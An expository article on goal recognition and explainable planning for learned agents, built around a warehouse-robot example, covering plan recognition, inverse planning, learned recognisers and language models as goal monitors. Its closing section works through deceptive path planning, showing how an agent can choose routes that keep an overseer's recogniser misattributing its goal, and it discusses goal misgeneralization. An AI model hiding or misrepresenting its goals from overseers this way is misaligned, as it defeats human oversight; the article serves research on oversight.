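# Explaining What a Learned Agent Is Trying to Do: Goal Inference and Explainable Planning

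## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve, usually by watching what it does. Explainable planning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on how a system that acts over many steps can explain those steps to a person. Both fields developed around programs whose goals someone had written down. Many agents today instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error in which the agent receives a numerical score called the reward. Nobody writes a goal into the agent itself, so an overseer, the person or team responsible for checking what the agent does and deciding whether to allow it, has to find out what its steps are for.

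A warehouse robot might move one square at a time on a floor of five columns and five rows. It starts in the middle of the bottom row. A charging station is in the top-left corner, and a parcel shelf is in the top-right corner. The robot moves up twice, then left. An overseer watching on a screen wants to know what the robot's goal is, why it moved left, and why it did not move right instead.

The charger and the shelf are both six moves from the start and four from the centre square, so the robot's two upward moves favour neither. The step to the left puts the robot three moves from the charger and five from the shelf. If it were heading for the shelf, it would have wasted two moves, so the charger is the better guess, provided that the robot tends not to waste moves. Goal recognition, the study of how to infer which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing, depends on an assumption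 of this kind, called the rationality assumption.

The overseer's other questions ask for an explanation. "Why not right?" is a contrastive question, which has the form "why this rather than that?" The alternative, here the right turn that the overseer had in mind, is called the foil. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that even a plain "why did you do that?" often implies a foil. When a plan is short and easy to follow, the person asking usually means "I would have done something else". They also reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer, since people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.

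### Plans and planners

A state describes everything that matters for the next choice at a given moment. On the warehouse floor, the state is the robot's square and, if there are crates, which squares are clear. An action changes the state. A plan is a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, such as up, up, left, left, up, up for the trip to the charger.

A symbolic planner is a program that finds a plan by searching, using a written model of what each action needs and does. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write such a model as $\mathcal{M} = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. Here $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the initial state, $G$ the goal and $C$ the cost of each action. With squares numbered by column and row from the bottom left, the robot's third move looks like this:

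```
move-left from (3,3) to (2,3)
  precondition:  robot at (3,3);  (2,3) is clear
  effect, adds:  robot at (2,3)
  effect, deletes:  robot at (3,3)
  cost:  1
```

The planner may use an action $a$ only in a state $s$ that contains all of the action's preconditions. The action then removes the deleted facts from the state and puts in the added ones:

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a)$$

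The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal when no valid plan has a lower cost. The goal usually specifies only part of the state. For instance, "Robot at (1,5)" doesn't specify where the crates are. A goal doesn't determine a single plan either. On an empty floor, fifteen different six-move plans take the robot to the charger, and all of them are optimal.

### Policies and rewards

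A fixed list of moves works only if every move succeeds. If a wheel slips on the second square, the remaining moves start from the wrong place. A policy avoids this problem because it is a rule that picks an action in every state the agent might meet. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Go left until you reach column 1, then go up" is a policy for the warehouse floor, and it leads to the charger from any square.

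Reinforcement learning is a way to find good policies in a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. On the warehouse floor, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of 25 squares and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of four moves. The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state. For example, a move might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. The reward function $R$ might give 100 for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

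The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's score from time $t$ onwards, its return, is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no slipping, a six-move trip to the charger has a return of about 59 and an eight-move trip has a return of about 48. A policy that maximises return will therefore take a short route, even though the designer did not specify that the agent should hurry.

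In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward function instead of specifying a goal in the agent. Maximising that function brings about what the designer wants, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that one can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. The hypothesis is open to dispute, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025) records that some participants at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany preferred the notion of a goal used in planning, which is a symbolic description of a class of states.

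### What an overseer can look up

Suppose a symbolic planner drives the robot. The overseer can open the problem file and read the goal. The overseer can also read the model of the task, which is fairly easy to understand because modellers in this field try to describe only what actions do and leave the choice among them to the planner. Fox and colleagues cite the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim for this, "axioms, not advice". The overseer can inspect the search too, since most planners choose at each decision point by a definite mechanism that gives the same result when rerun. Execution then leaves a trace of observations and actions.

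This kind of access provides written facts from which one could build an explanation, but it is not yet an explanation. Fox and colleagues claim only that the reasons for a choice are transparent to the programmer. Many planners rank actions by an estimated distance to the goal, computed from a simplified version of the problem, and a printout of those estimates would mean little to a warehouse manager.

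A deep reinforcement learning agent contains no explicit statement of its goal. It often has no model of the task either, since some algorithms learn to act without learning what their actions do. "Deep" means that a neural network computes the policy. The network takes in the layout of the floor and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The overseer can inspect the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. The overseer can also watch the agent's behaviour and, given access to the training code, read the reward function.

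Some agents provide a little more information. Many algorithms train the network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a robot trained to reach the charger, accurate estimates at the centre square would be about 73 for left and 59 for right. The overseer can see from these estimates that left has the higher expected return, but not what that return comes from.

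### The trained objective and the pursued goal

An agent's trained objective is distinct from its pursued goal. The trained objective is the reward function used in training, while the pursued goal is the outcome that best explains what the agent does, including in situations unlike its training. People can easily mistake the reward function for the agent's goal because it is the only readable statement of purpose in the system.

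*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to show how an agent's goal can differ from the goal its training objective encodes. A simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which lies in the top-left corner in nearly all of the training mazes. A policy that always heads for that corner does almost as well in training as one that heads for the cheese, and training may produce either. The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is elsewhere. If the mouse then runs competently to the empty corner, its behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this as a problem in which deployed agents may pursue goals at odds with those the training objective encodes.

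The same could be true of the warehouse robot. If the charger was in the top-left corner in every training layout, the robot's behaviour fits the goal of reaching that corner just as well as the goal of reaching the charger, even though the reward code specifies the charger.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues more generally that reward acts on a network during training by reinforcing some computations over others. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish may strengthen routines for recognising and seeking rubbish, but it does not follow that the trained robot values the reward signal, or that the reward function describes how good the robot considers each outcome. Turner also makes a stronger claim, predicting that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The distinction between objective and goal does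 not depend on that prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes a narrower point that is harder to dispute. A policy can consistently earn high reward without the model internally representing reward, so a high score alone is no evidence that a model seeks reward.

A reward function can also fail to express what its designer wanted. An overseer might catch this fault in the objective by reading the code, but reading the code won't reveal a gap between the objective and the goal the agent pursues.

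### Why explaining one step does not explain the sequence

Much work on explaining neural networks began with classifiers, which make one decision at a time. A common tool is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For the robot at the centre square, it might highlight the clear square to the left and the charger in the corner.

In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview of the field, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) accept that attribution may reveal which features influenced the choice of a particular action. They object that it leaves out how the action serves the agent's aims in the long run and how the agent would deal with what might follow. For example, attribution could highlight a charger whether a robot is going to it or using it as a landmark on the way to something else.

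The reason for an action in a plan can lie several hours ahead. Fox and colleagues describe a real case in which a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak. During the peak, the network had to deliver its supply within thermal limits, and demand would be too high to leave room for reconfiguring the flows. An attribution for the afternoon action could at best point to conditions in the afternoon, such as the light load. Planning researchers have long dealt with this problem by recording causal links, which connect an action to the later action that it makes possible.

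A description of the whole policy can still leave out the goal. "Go left until you reach column 1, then go up" is completely transparent, but it mentions neither a charger nor a corner. In their Dagstuhl report, Baier and colleagues argue that explanations of isolated actions do not deal with the full complexity of sequential decisions, and that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help.

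Yet these two kinds make up nearly all of the literature on explainable reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, Saulières (2025) counted 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. Saulières attributes this to the influence of research on classifiers, which explains either a single output or the whole model. The overseer of the warehouse robot needs explanations of sequences, the kind that researchers have studied least.

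### Four views of how to know a goal

One view is that the overseer should infer the goal from behaviour. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) define plan recognition as inferring an agent's goals and plans from its observed behaviour, and they aim to assign a probability to each candidate goal. The arithmetic about wasted moves is a rough version of this.

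Another approach is for the agent to explain how its behaviour differs from what the listener expects. Sreedharan and colleagues hold that people need an explanation when the agent's behaviour does not fit their mental model, meaning their beliefs about the starting state, goal, actions and costs of its task. An overseer who thinks the battery is full will be puzzled when the agent goes to the charger, so the agent should tell them that the battery is nearly empty. This is called model reconciliation. According to Baier and colleagues' overview, researchers have hardly begun to apply it to reinforcement learning.

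A third approach examines the network's activations. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from them, and test whether the probe can distinguish a robot heading for the charger from one heading for the shelf before their paths diverge.

The last view holds that an agent can have a goal without containing anything that corresponds to it. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its intentions. On this view, saying that the robot wants to reach the charger means that an observer who describes it that way will predict its moves better than one who describes it differently.

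## Inferring a goal from observed actions

The overseer guessed that the warehouse robot was going to the charger because its step to the left would have wasted two moves on a trip to the shelf. Inferring goals from behaviour is attractive because a program can do this kind of reasoning exactly, and researchers can test the program on agents whose goals they already know. The program needs a list of candidate goals and a precise form of the rationality assumption. Recognition methods differ mainly in which form of the assumption they use, and much of the field's progress has come from loosening it.

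### Libraries of plans

Early goal recognisers compared an agent's actions with a plan library, a handwritten collection of ways to carry out each task. Kautz and Allen (1986) is a standard example. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) calls such recognisers logical because they infer a goal when the observed behaviour is necessary or sufficient for achieving it.

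Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, define a library as a graph with the goal at its root. Some nodes offer a choice of methods, others list steps the agent must complete, and the leaves are single actions. They wrote four libraries for the tactics of a simulated soccer team, including "frontal attack" and "fall back", and used a planner to check whether any of them could have produced a sequence of actions. Running forward and then kicking the ball matched a library, but no library could have produced the sequence when it also included turning to a player before the kick.

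A system that relies on a plan library cannot recognise a method missing from that library, so it is poorly suited to observing a learned agent, which may have found methods that nobody thought of. Plan libraries also have trouble with an agent that has two goals at once because, as Ramírez and Geffner pointed out in 2010, it isn't clear when a plan for each goal can be combined into a single plan for both.

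### Keeping the goals that fit

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. The overseer supplies a model of the task and a list of candidate goals, and the planner works out the plans. A goal stays on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. Any number of other actions can come in between, so the overseer does not have to see everything the agent does.

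Planners have no built-in way of handling observations. Ramírez and Geffner got round this by adding a bookkeeping fact to the model for each observed action. The fact becomes true when the agent performs that action after the observed actions that came before it. Making these facts into extra goals forces the planner to find a plan that fits. If $c(G)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$, and $c(G,O)$ is the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that fits the observations $O$, then the goal stays on the list when

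$$c(G,O) = c(G)$$

In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan has to include the observed actions, only "tray" can still be spelled in 14, so it must be the word. The warehouse robot moved up, up and left. Its shortest route to the charger takes six moves, whether or not the route has to include those three. The shortest route to the shelf also takes six, but it takes eight if it has to include them, so the shelf is ruled out.

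The filter needs a fair amount of evidence to narrow down candidates that resemble each other. In tests with about 20 candidate words, it kept about ten on average when 10% of the actions were visible, and 1.2 when all the actions were visible.

A more serious problem is that a single wasted step can make the filter reject every goal. Suppose the robot moves up, up and left, steps back to the right, and then goes left again on its way to the charger. The shortest trip to the charger that includes this detour takes eight moves instead of six, and the shortest one to the shelf takes ten. Neither goal has an optimal plan that fits, so the filter rejects both, even though the robot is clearly still heading somewhere. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, call the inability to handle even slightly suboptimal plans a significant limitation. It matters a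 great deal for learned agents because training rarely guarantees an optimal policy.

### Turning extra cost into a probability

In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner stopped asking whether an agent's behaviour was optimal and measured how far it departed from what the goal would lead one to expect. For each candidate goal, the planner finds two costs. One is $c(G,O)$, the lowest cost of reaching the goal while complying with the observations. The other is $c(G,\bar{O})$, the lowest cost of reaching it while not complying with them. The method uses the difference:

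$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})$$

A large positive difference means that an agent with this goal could have reached it much more efficiently by acting otherwise. If the difference is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have made the agent's plan less efficient, so the goal predicts those actions well.

To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as cost rises:

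$$P(O \mid G) = \alpha' e^{-\beta\, c(G,O)} \qquad P(\bar{O} \mid G) = \alpha' e^{-\beta\, c(G,\bar{O})}$$

The agent either complies with the observations or it doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. This fixes the constant $\alpha'$ and gives the likelihood, the probability of the observations if the agent has goal $G$:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G,O)}}$$

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior $P(G)$, which is how probable the goal was before anyone watched the agent. The result is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observations:

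$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

For the robot that moved up, up and left, the difference is 0 for the charger and 2 for the shelf. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the charger is the goal rises to 81%.

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer assumes that the agent is rational. Masters and Sardina explain that values above 1 penalise slight deviations from the optimum, while values between 0 and 1 suit an observer who is more sceptical about the agent's rationality. The same three moves give the charger a probability of 97% with $\beta = 2$ and 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. The overseer's confidence therefore depends heavily on the value of $\beta$, which the moves do not determine.

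This formula still works after the detour that left the earlier filter with no possible goals. After up, up, left, right and left, the differences are 2 for the charger and 4 for the shelf, and with $\beta = 1$ the charger's probability is 87%, up from 81% before the detour. Erratic movement would make many human observers less sure of the goal, but this formula can raise the probability of the leading goal.

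An ordinary planner can find both costs by solving the problem twice for each candidate goal, once with the last bookkeeping fact required to be true and once with it required to be false.

#### A worked example

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and could be heading for any of six goals, labelled A to F. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost $\sqrt{2}$. The agent eventually reaches E by a wandering path that fits no optimal plan for any goal, so the 2009 filter would reject all six.

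After the sixth step, reaching A costs $7 + 3\sqrt{2}$ for an agent that complies with the observations and $1 + 5\sqrt{2}$ for one that does not. The differences for A and C are

$$\Delta(A,O) = (7 + 3\sqrt{2}) - (1 + 5\sqrt{2}) = 6 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 3.17$$

$$\Delta(C,O) = 2(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 0.83$$

With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so with equal priors C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. A, B and C are the most probable goals until step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. The method finds the true goal, E, but favours other goals for much of the walk because the agent's path up to then fits them better.

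#### What the likelihood leaves out

Ramírez and Geffner reject the seemingly simpler comparison of $c(G,O)$ with $c(G)$, the cost of the best plan overall, because it misses some evidence. For example, suppose an agent can move only up, down, left and right, and has three possible goals, one directly overhead and the others up and to either side. If its first move is up, $c(G,O)$ equals $c(G)$ for all three goals, so the comparison can't distinguish them. But an agent going to the goal overhead almost had to make that move, while an agent going to either of the others could just as well have started sideways. The move is therefore more likely if the agent is going to the goal overhead, and that goal should gain probability.

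Masters and Sardina show that this matters less in navigation. If complying with the observations adds any cost, the lowest-cost route overall doesn't comply with them. It is then also the lowest-cost route that doesn't comply, so the two formulas give the same difference. The simpler formula takes less than half the time to compute. Masters and Sardina also show that one can rank the candidate goals from the agent's present location alone, because the cost so far is the same for every goal. Each goal's score is its distance from the agent's present location minus its distance from the start, and lower scores rank higher. For the warehouse robot, the charger scores $3 - 6 = -3$ and the shelf scores $5 - 6 = -1$, so the charger ranks first. An airport security team could calculate in advance which parts of the terminal indicate that someone is heading for a particular gate, and watch only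 those.

The likelihood also doesn't account for how many plans there are. Of the fifteen shortest routes from the robot's starting square to the charger, only three begin with up, up and left. If the robot picked one of these routes at random, the probability of those moves would be 0.2. The formula gives 0.5 because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that complies with the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans on each side are unique or differ in cost. Those conditions do not hold on an open floor with many equally short routes.

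### How often it finds the goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of task. In Block Words, the agent arranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of 20 words. Ramírez and Geffner took an optimal plan for a hidden word, showed the method a fraction of the plan's actions, and checked whether the hidden word was among the goals the method ranked most likely. Each figure in the table is an average over 15 problems, and the number in brackets is how many goals tied for first place.

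| Actions visible | Optimal planner | Planner stopped after 240 seconds | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% (6.0) | 75% (4.8) | 0% (1.7) |
| 30% | 100% (3.3) | 100% (3.0) | 50% (2.0) |
| 50% | 100% (2.2) | 100% (2.2) | 54% (1.2) |
| 70% | 100% (1.3) | 100% (1.3) | 73% (1.2) |
| 100% | 100% (1.1) | 100% (1.1) | 73% (1.1) |

With exact costs, the hidden word always ranked first or tied for first. At 10% this result is weaker than it appears, since six words tied for first on average, but by 70% one word usually ranked first alone. However, the optimal planner needed between 20 and 35 minutes per problem to compute these costs.

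The greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, needed less than a minute. With 10% of the actions visible, it never ranked the hidden word among the most likely goals. This is probably because the method subtracts one plan cost from another. If both are rough overestimates, the error can easily be larger than the one or two moves that separate the right word from the wrong ones. Greedy planning did much better on the other five tasks, where it found the hidden goal in 60% to 100% of problems at the same level of visibility. Still, the Block Words result shows that a sound theory of recognition can fail completely when its cost estimates are poor.

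The observed behaviour in these tests came from plans for known goals, as in most of the field, and no trained network was involved. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that this practice has made recognisers look better than they are. Planners using the same family of search methods produced the standard datasets, which do not test whether a recogniser can identify one goal from several different plans.

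Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal and tested a landmark recogniser on them. A landmark here is an action that every plan for a goal must include, and the recogniser picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. In one example with half of the actions visible, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. Across the dataset with 10% visible, average precision (the share of selected goals that were correct) was 57% when success on at least one plan in five was enough, and 13% when success on all five was required. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%. Recognition therefore works well across different plans when the whole plan is visible, but early guesses may depend on the kind of plan that the planner used for the test data tends to produce.

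### Inverse planning and human judgement

Baker and colleagues arrived at a similar method from psychology. They wanted to know how people infer goals from movement, and proposed that people do something like planning in reverse. Their model, Bayesian inverse planning, treats the observed agent as acting in a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is more likely to choose actions that lead cheaply to its goal:

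$$P(a \mid s, G) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_G(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_G(s,a)$ is the negative of the expected cost of reaching $G$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying these probabilities over the observed steps gives the likelihood of the whole path under each goal, and Bayes' rule converts these likelihoods into a probability for each goal. For the warehouse robot, each of the two upward moves is equally likely under both goals, so they cancel out. With $\beta = 1$, the step to the left is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely for a robot going to the charger as for one going to the shelf. The probability that the robot is going to the charger is therefore 88%, slightly higher than the 81% from the method that compares whole plans.

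Inverse planning can handle actions with uncertain results, as when a wheel sometimes slips, while the planner-based method assumes that every action succeeds. But Ramírez and Geffner note that inverse planning requires the value of $Q_G$ for every action, state and goal, which takes a lot of computation and memory in a large task. It also needs an unbroken record of the agent's actions from the start.

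Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the model with people's judgements. One version gives the agent a single fixed goal. Another allows the goal to change along the way, and a third allows a subgoal, such as a stop at the post office on the way home. The simplest uses only the agent's last move and treats whatever the agent moved towards as its goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused at certain points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went round the wall, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The last-move model did not capture this difference and gave the two goals about equal probability. If the dot then turned towards B, viewers quickly switched to B.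 The fixed-goal model did not switch as quickly because it still gave full weight to the earlier part of the path.

A second group of 16 saw a longer path and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. In the last experiment, 23 people watched one agent make several trips from different starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

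| Model | Judging during the path | Judging an earlier point | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but they come from different models. Allowing the goal to change works best for judging a path, and allowing subgoals works best for predicting a new one. What an observer infers therefore depends on the kinds of goal the observer considers as well as on the rationality assumption. The last-move model's score of 0.96 is also a reason for caution, because a crude rule gave nearly the same answers as the full calculation on most of the paths in the first experiment.

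The difficulty with subgoals is that enough of them can explain any path perfectly, since each odd turn can be treated as a stop the agent meant to make. Baker and colleagues handle this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a subgoal is inferred only if it explains a good deal of the agent's behavior. Their participants reasoned similarly. A small deviation on one trip did not persuade them that the agent had a subgoal, but large detours through the same spot from several starting points did. An overseer could test the warehouse robot this way by starting it from different corners and checking whether it always passes through the same square.

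*Action understanding as inverse planning* provides good evidence about how people judge goals, but weaker evidence that their judgements are correct, because the experimenters designed the paths themselves and measured how closely the model agreed with viewers. They also told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals, an assurance nobody can give the overseer of a learned agent. Later researchers extended the approach beyond goals. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists beliefs, preferences, costs and habits among the things such models infer much as people do.

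### Replacing the planner with learned policies

Planner-based recognition needs a written model of the task, which the overseer of a learned agent may not have. Goal recognition as reinforcement learning removes this requirement. The recogniser trains its own policy for each candidate goal, then checks which one best matches the observed behaviour.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes two systems of this kind. GRAQL learns the values $Q_g(s,a)$ for each goal by trial and error, converts them into a policy, and measures how far the observed actions diverge from it. DRACO trains neural networks instead, so it can also handle continuous movement, such as a robot arm's. Both must be trained separately for every goal. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither can adapt in practice to goals that appear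 later, though several successors can.

These recognisers still depend on the assumption that the observed agent is rational, meaning that it acts like a policy trained to maximise reward for its goal. Elhadad and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using the example of a person who has two equally short routes to the grocery store and always takes the one through the park. If that person sets off in the other direction, someone who knows the habit will infer that they are going to work. A recogniser that treats all shortest routes as equally likely cannot infer this.

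GRAIL, their own system, learns from examples of how the agent behaves. It takes demonstrations of the agent pursuing each goal and trains a policy $\pi_g$ to imitate them. When a new sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ comes in, it scores each goal by how closely that goal's policy would have reproduced the actions:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\| \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \right\|^2$$

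The inferred goal is the one with the highest score. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. The first, behavioural cloning, copies the demonstrated action in each state. The second, GAIL, trains the policy until another network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The third, AIRL, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

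The first tests used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and measured success with the F1-score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. In the park problem, the agent had a consistent preference among equally short routes. All three versions of GRAIL scored 1 with between 20% and 40% of the path visible, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance.

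In the next experiment, the agent made pointless turns before each action, so its behaviour was inefficient. With six candidate goals and 10% of the path visible, GRAQL scored 0.31 and the GRAIL versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47. At 30% visibility, GRAQL reached 0.57 and GRAIL with behavioural cloning reached 0.84. But GRAQL came out slightly ahead with only two goals and 10% visibility, and it also did better on small sets of goals when the agent took the shortest path. The shortest-path result is to be expected, since an observer who correctly assumes an ideal agent needs fewer examples of its habits.

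Elhadad and colleagues wrote the observed agent's paths by hand in MiniGrid, but their other test, PandaReach, used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network moved a simulated robot arm to one of four targets, and the recogniser received just 2% of the movement. When the arm's actions were noisy, GRAIL improved on DRACO's F1-score by up to about 0.4. This test is the most direct evidence here that an observer can recover a learned agent's goal from a very small part of its behaviour.

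The result depends on 150 demonstrations for each target, from an agent whose target was already known. Instead of assuming that the agent is efficient, GRAIL assumes that it will behave as it did in the demonstrations and that they were labelled correctly. If the warehouse robot's charger stayed in one corner during the demonstrations, GRAIL would still label a trip to that corner "charger" after the charger had moved. GRAIL also has to choose from a fixed list of goals, so it would name one of them even if the robot was pursuing something else.

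### Language models as recognisers

A large language model can infer goals using what it learned from text, without a planner or demonstrations. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four such models without giving them worked examples ("zero-shot"). Each prompt contained a formal model of the task, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then explain its reasoning.

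The tasks were stacking blocks, moving around a campus, making deliveries by truck and working at a dock. As in the older studies, the observed actions came from benchmark plans, not a trained network. Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a landmark recogniser. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those ranked highest. Precision also falls when a recogniser names several goals.

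| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% visible | Accuracy, all visible | Precision, 10% visible | Precision, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the landmark method when given all of the actions. Its lead in accuracy with only 10% of the actions is less impressive, because it named almost five goals per problem on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o barely improved with ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it was relying on how plausible the goals are in general and not taking account of what the agent did.

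The prompt may have contributed to the poor results. It omitted the fact that the list of actions could have gaps. Some models detected that an action was impossible given the one before it, and then labeled the whole sequence invalid or gave every goal the same score. The prompt also required scores before reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B produced seven to twelve times as much output per problem as GPT-4o, so part of its advantage may come from working through the problem at greater length. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen 3.5-9B wrote even more and often returned no answer.

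The explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o's explanations sometimes contradicted its own scores, and in one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. An overseer who uses a language model to monitor another agent should judge the model by how often it picks the right goal, not by how convincing its explanations sound. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the experiments, but later models may do better.

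### Agents that reveal or hide their goals

So far we have assumed that the agent ignores its observer, but an agent with a model of the recogniser can choose actions to influence what the recogniser infers. Legible planning means choosing a plan that makes the goal easy to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) defines the most legible plan as the one that reaches the goal and brings the observer's posterior closest to an ideal in which the true goal has probability 1 and every other goal has probability 0. The paper also defines a weighted version that scores the plan after each step, so that a designer can favour plans that reveal the goal early.

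The warehouse robot has a legible route to the charger that takes no extra moves. If it goes two moves left and then four up, the recogniser from 2010 (with $\beta = 1$ and equal priors) gives the charger a probability of 81% after one move and 97% after two. If it starts with two upward moves, the probability is still 50% after both. Both routes take six moves, so a planner that minimises only the number of moves will not favour the clearer one.

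Persiani and Hellström found that making a plan more legible generally makes it less efficient, and that some tasks leave little room for improvement. They had to add a term to their method to balance legibility and efficiency. Earlier research on robot arms by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had found the same trade-off, with the arm swinging wide to show which object it was reaching for. Persiani and Hellström also describe a later study in which people working alongside such a robot found that legible movements made the collaboration smoother.

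The agent also has to know how the observer sees the task. Persiani and Hellström call this a second-order theory of mind, in which the robot estimates what the observer believes about it. If the overseer wrongly thinks that crates block the left side of the floor, a step to the left won't suggest to them that the agent is heading for the charger, even if that would be clear to someone with an accurate map.

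Deceptive path planning uses the same posterior to hide the agent's goal, by choosing a route that keeps the probability of the true goal low or raises the probability of a false one. Persiani and Hellström describe a planner by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati that can produce either legible or obfuscating plans, depending on the estimate that guides its search. The same three researchers later handled a friendly observer and a hostile one at once.

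The warehouse robot can hide its goal in as few moves as it takes to show it. If it goes up four times and then left twice, the recogniser's probability for the charger stays at 50% until the fifth of the six moves. With two extra moves, the robot can mislead the recogniser. It steps right, goes up the fourth column to the top row, and then goes left along that row to the charger. For the first five of these eight moves, the recogniser assigns the shelf a probability of 81%.

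The recogniser makes this mistake because its likelihood assumes that only the cost of reaching the goal affects the agent's choices. An overseer who suspected deception could change the likelihood to allow for misleading routes. But then a robot moving steadily towards the shelf could be going there or only pretending to, and the overseer could infer much less from the same five moves.

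## Explaining a plan by correcting what the listener believes about the task

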